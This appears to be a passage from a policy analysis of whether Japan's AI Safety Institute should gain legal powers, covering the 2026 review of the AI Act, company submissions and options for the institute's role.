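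Saito's figures support the argument better for companies than for the public. Among Japanese people who did not use generative AI, 40.4% said they had no need for it and 38.6% did not know how to use it. Far fewer mentioned safety or data leaks. A trusted evaluation might reassure a hospital or a bank, but it would not give most of these people a reason to start using generative AI.

The institute also has a practical reason to work with industry. People who build care robots or run hospital systems know how those systems fail, and an institute with about 30 staff could not hire experts in every field. It can use their knowledge without letting them make the final judgement. The institute's guide recommends outside evaluators for objectivity, and the same advice would apply to a benchmark that companies helped to write.

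The United States also mixes these aims. According to the Cabinet Office, the American centre has focused more on competitiveness and national security since it dropped "safety" from its name. Its work includes evaluating AI from rival countries and studying how widely foreign systems are used. This gives it reason to be harder on foreign models than on American ones, but it also has agreements to test leading American models before release, so a promotional aim need not stop a government body from testing. By mid-2026, the Japanese institute had published too few evaluations to show whether it would release a result that embarrassed a Japanese company or a foreign investor.

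## Should it have legal powers over AI developers?

The institute has no legal powers over AI developers, and the government's plan to amend the AI Act would probably leave it without any. Under the amendment, which a government panel outlined on 27 November 2026, the state could give orders to providers of powerful AI systems and punish those that disobeyed. The institute would get a larger role, most likely as the state's technical adviser. This division of work is sensible, but it may not give the institute access to models before release.

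### What the law allows now

Under Article 16 of the AI Act, the state collects information on how people develop and use AI, and analyses cases in which developing or using AI for an improper purpose or in an unsuitable way has infringed citizens' rights or interests. It then uses the results to give businesses and others guidance, advice and information, and takes "other necessary measures". Under Article 7, businesses that use AI are to cooperate with national and local policy. Neither article carries a penalty, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a small Japanese news site, noted in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*.

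These powers belong to the state, and the institute can only help the state use them. If a developer refuses to let the institute test a new model, the institute can ask again, or wait until the model is on sale and test it as any customer could. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the institute can download the model and test it without permission. The institute can also alert the ministries, which could start an inquiry under Article 16, but the Act gives the state no way to punish a developer that ignores the inquiry.

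In December 2024 the expert panel that prepared the law called for a legal basis for seeking information from companies in Japan and abroad, according to Jiji Press (2024) in *AI事業者協力へ法整備*. The panel wanted regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. It also asked the government to keep studying what rules future risks might require, according to the official summary of its report, *AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025).

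### The review of autumn 2026

By October 2026 the government was considering fines for companies that neglected to prevent cyberattacks, refused an inquiry or disobeyed an order, according to a Yomiuri newspaper report cited in Jeong (2026), *日, 변호사·세무사 업무 AI 도입 규제 완화 제도 정비 추진*. The plan that emerged in November was narrower.

The Cabinet Office asked a working group of seven people to review the law. Its chair was George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, and the other members were two academics, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. Three of the seven had already worked on the question for the LDP. In February 2024, the month the institute opened, Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) wrote *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, a draft on whether frontier models needed legal rules.

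At the first meeting, on 28 October, members disagreed about how far to go. According to the minutes, which do not name the speakers, one said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another pointed out that the article assumes that someone's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether the state could demand a report when there was only a risk of harm. There was also a gap in the law, because industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI and not its development or testing.

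Other members warned against using an AI law for every risk, and said companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them. The members also discussed emergency orders and immediate penalties where public safety was at stake, and what to do about open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify.

On 11 November the working group's secretariat presented a proposal that divided AI systems by capability and risks by type. The secretariat saw a strong need for new law only where a system above a certain level of capability posed a specified risk. Existing laws and voluntary guidelines would cover everything else. The secretariat also wanted to regulate companies that provide AI services before considering rules for users. One aim was to let the government act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it, according to Kyodo News, as relayed by ITHome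 (2026) in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施*.

### The draft of 18 November

A week later, the working group circulated a draft outline of its conclusions. Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) described it in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*. The draft lists five matters for the law to cover:

1. a duty on providers to take measures against the risks of their AI
2. a duty to report serious harm, and to answer when the state demands a report
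3. a power for the state to recommend safety measures and to order them
4. penalties for breaking the reporting duty or disobeying an order
5. an expanded role for the institute.

The secretariat's proposal of 11 November had not included the last item, although the institute's role was on that meeting's agenda. The working group noted in the draft that the institute evaluates the safety of AI models, but did not explain what the expansion would involve.

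The working group called the penalties "indirect", meaning they would punish companies for defying the state, not for how they develop or use AI. Suppose a chatbot explains how to attack a hospital's network because its provider never built proper safeguards. The provider would not face a penalty under the new rules for that failure alone. The government would first ask for a report and recommend a remedy. It could punish the provider for withholding the report or, later, for disobeying an order to fix the problem.

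This protects companies from punishment under a vague standard, which matters when nobody can say exactly what adequate safeguards are. But a careless provider can wait for the government to notice. The government would also need good technical evidence before recommending anything, and the institute is an obvious source.

As a reason for going beyond voluntary cooperation, the working group wrote that some businesses had not cooperated with state inquiries under Article 16. The draft does not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so readers cannot tell whether the businesses hid something serious or merely protected trade secrets. Still, the 2024 panel had wanted regulation where voluntary action could not be relied on, and the government now had at least some cases of that kind. Those cases involved requests for information, and failing to cooperate with them is not quite the same as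 refusing to let the institute test a model.

The new duties would apply to a fairly small group of providers, those whose AI was capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and whose service was used to a certain extent by people in Japan. The working group was considering an exemption for specialised services with little risk. It was also wary of putting the same duties on a company that merely builds another firm's model into its product.

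The draft gives no figure for the level of capability. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk when developers use at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train a general-purpose model, and laws in California and other states use 10<sup>26</sup>. At the October meeting, a member objected that the computing needed would fall over time and that Japan would also have to measure what models can do. Such measurement would be work for a body like the institute, and a result near the threshold could decide whether a company had any legal duties.

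### What the companies asked for

On 11 November, the working group heard from the Japanese companies NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, from Google, and from the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office did not publish the papers from Sakana AI or OpenAI.

Anthropic was the most in favour of regulation. It told the working group that voluntary efforts by developers were "insufficient", and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested requiring developers to report serious incidents and to publish or submit a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one evaluation of a model and one report, so that companies would not have to repeat both for each government. This could benefit the institute if other governments accepted its tests, but if Japan accepted American or British results instead, it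 would have less reason to test the same models itself.

Google asked the government to avoid a rigid approach and duties that apply before a company offers its AI. It wanted any incident reports to fit the existing system for cyber incidents and to cover only cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. It argued that the safety standards should apply to every provider, whatever its size or home country and whether or not it publishes its model weights. Google's position would largely rule out compulsory pre-deployment evaluation, which the institute would use to find dangerous abilities before they cause damage.

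SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that builds Japanese language models, was more worried about fairness between domestic and foreign firms. It said that if the rules did not apply to services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan. It also asked the government to demand only necessary information and to take care with trade secrets.

Members of the working group had raised the same worry about foreign firms in October. Their draft would cover foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent, but that would not ensure that the companies comply. Japan can more easily inspect an office in Tokyo than a laboratory in California, and the most capable models come from abroad. A foreign company with Japanese customers and staff has much more to lose by ignoring an order than a developer that releases open weights and has no business in Japan.

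### The outline of 27 November

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo gave more detail, according to ITHome (2026) in *日本拟修改人工智能法*. Providers would have to make their systems refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and prevent the systems from autonomously breaking into other companies' servers. If the government found the measures inadequate, it would make a recommendation, then issue an order, and finally impose a penalty. Users would not face penalties.

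Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, gives the size of the penalties and describes the institute's new role, which neither of the other accounts does. His article appeared on Paktechstan, a small technology site, so its details need confirmation. He reports fines of up to ¥100 million, or about $628,000, for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. The government could also inspect companies on site, publish the names of those that did not comply, and punish false reports.

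If those figures are right, the fine would be small for a leading AI company. The working group's comparison lists maximum fines of $1 million under the American state laws and 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under EU law. Publicity or the risk of prison for a manager might have more effect than the fine.

Faisal also writes that the institute would assess how capable AI systems are and whether their safeguards are adequate. Its findings would then have legal weight for the first time, because its assessment could bring a company under the law, and a poor result could lead to a recommendation and then an order. Companies would therefore have good reason to contest the institute's tests, even though it would not issue the order itself.

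It is less clear who would issue the orders, as all the reports refer to "the government" or "the state" without naming a minister or ministry. This matters because no single minister is responsible for the institute. If the Cabinet Office issued the orders, it would depend on the work of a body it did not supervise as of July. If METI issued them, it would have to regulate an industry it also promotes.

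The government aims to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal expects this in the 2027 ordinary session. Ordinary sessions usually open in mid-January. Until the Diet passes the bill, companies remain under the 2025 rules, and the government can still change the institute's role.

### A voluntary evaluator

Under the LDP's proposal of December 2025, developers would choose whether to commission tests from the institute. This arrangement needs no new law. It also suits testing, because testers often need help from a developer's engineers, who may speak more freely to people who cannot punish their company.

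The UK institute is the best test of this design. It cannot compel developers to hand over their models, but it built up privileged access to leading ones, so compulsion is not always necessary. That access has proved fragile, though. In September 2026, the US government reportedly asked developers to submit their models to American testing first. The Japanese institute has a much weaker record to bargain with.

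Even a legal power might not secure early access. An American developer would probably put a request from the US government ahead of a demand from the Japanese government. Japan could make early testing a condition of offering the model there, but the company might respond by releasing it in Japan later than elsewhere, which would be a serious drawback for a government that wants rapid adoption.

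Voluntary testing may also be least likely to cover the models that most need it, because companies are more likely to volunteer if they trust their safeguards or want a good relationship with the government.

### A technical adviser to the state

The November plan comes closest to this design. A minister would have the power to demand reports and give orders, and the institute would supply the evidence. The Cabinet Office had already outlined a similar arrangement, without the penalties, in *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, its slides on the voluntary guidelines under the AI Act. It expected the institute to carry out technical evaluations of models based on those guidelines.

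If a ministry held the legal powers, the institute could concentrate on testing while the ministry's legal staff dealt with hearings and appeals. The minister could also weigh a test result against other considerations and answer to the Diet for the decision. The institute could publish its findings separately, so that people could see when the minister had chosen not to act on them.

The separation may not reassure developers much. If the institute passes everything it learns to a minister who can issue orders, a company will be careful about what it shares voluntarily. The law could reduce this problem by protecting trade secrets and specifying which findings the institute must pass on, such as evidence of imminent serious harm. The working group promised care with confidential information but left the details for later.

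A larger weakness is that none of the draft's five matters is a duty to submit a model for testing. The state could demand a report, but a report may describe the company's own tests without letting anyone repeat them. On-site inspections might help if inspectors could run the model. The draft also ties its duties to AI services in use in Japan, so it is unclear how far they would apply to an unreleased model. Unless the bill resolves these problems, the institute would still need the developer's consent to evaluate a model before deployment.

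The government could add a narrow duty to the bill, requiring providers above the threshold to give the institute access to a new model for a fixed period before offering it in Japan. The institute would test only for the specified risks. Google would object to any duty before release, and the delay would be a real drawback for users. Accepting a trusted foreign institute's results, as Anthropic suggested, would shorten the delay.

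### A regulator in its own right

The third option is to let the institute demand access, issue orders and impose penalties itself. The people who understood a test would then decide how to respond to the results, without waiting for several ministries to agree. This could save days in an emergency, and it would be clear who was responsible if the regulator failed to act.

The present institute, with its small staff and part-time director, is badly suited to regulating AI developers. Staff seconded from companies could have to investigate their own employer or its competitors. These arrangements are tolerable in a body that writes guides with industry, but a regulator would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and probably a full-time head. The Diet would also have to give the institute its own legal basis.

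Legal powers would also disrupt the institute's existing work. Companies now help it write benchmarks and try out tests, and they would have to consider whether what they revealed could lead to an order against them. Regulators in other industries operate despite this tension, so the objection is not decisive, but those regulators usually start with more staff and clearer standards than the institute has.

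The November draft gives the state, not the institute, the power to issue recommendations and orders. According to reports on the outline, the institute would at most assess AI systems. The case for a separate regulator could become stronger if ministers repeatedly ignored the institute's warnings or took too long to act on them. As of November 2026, the institute had not had the chance to give such a warning with legal force behind it.
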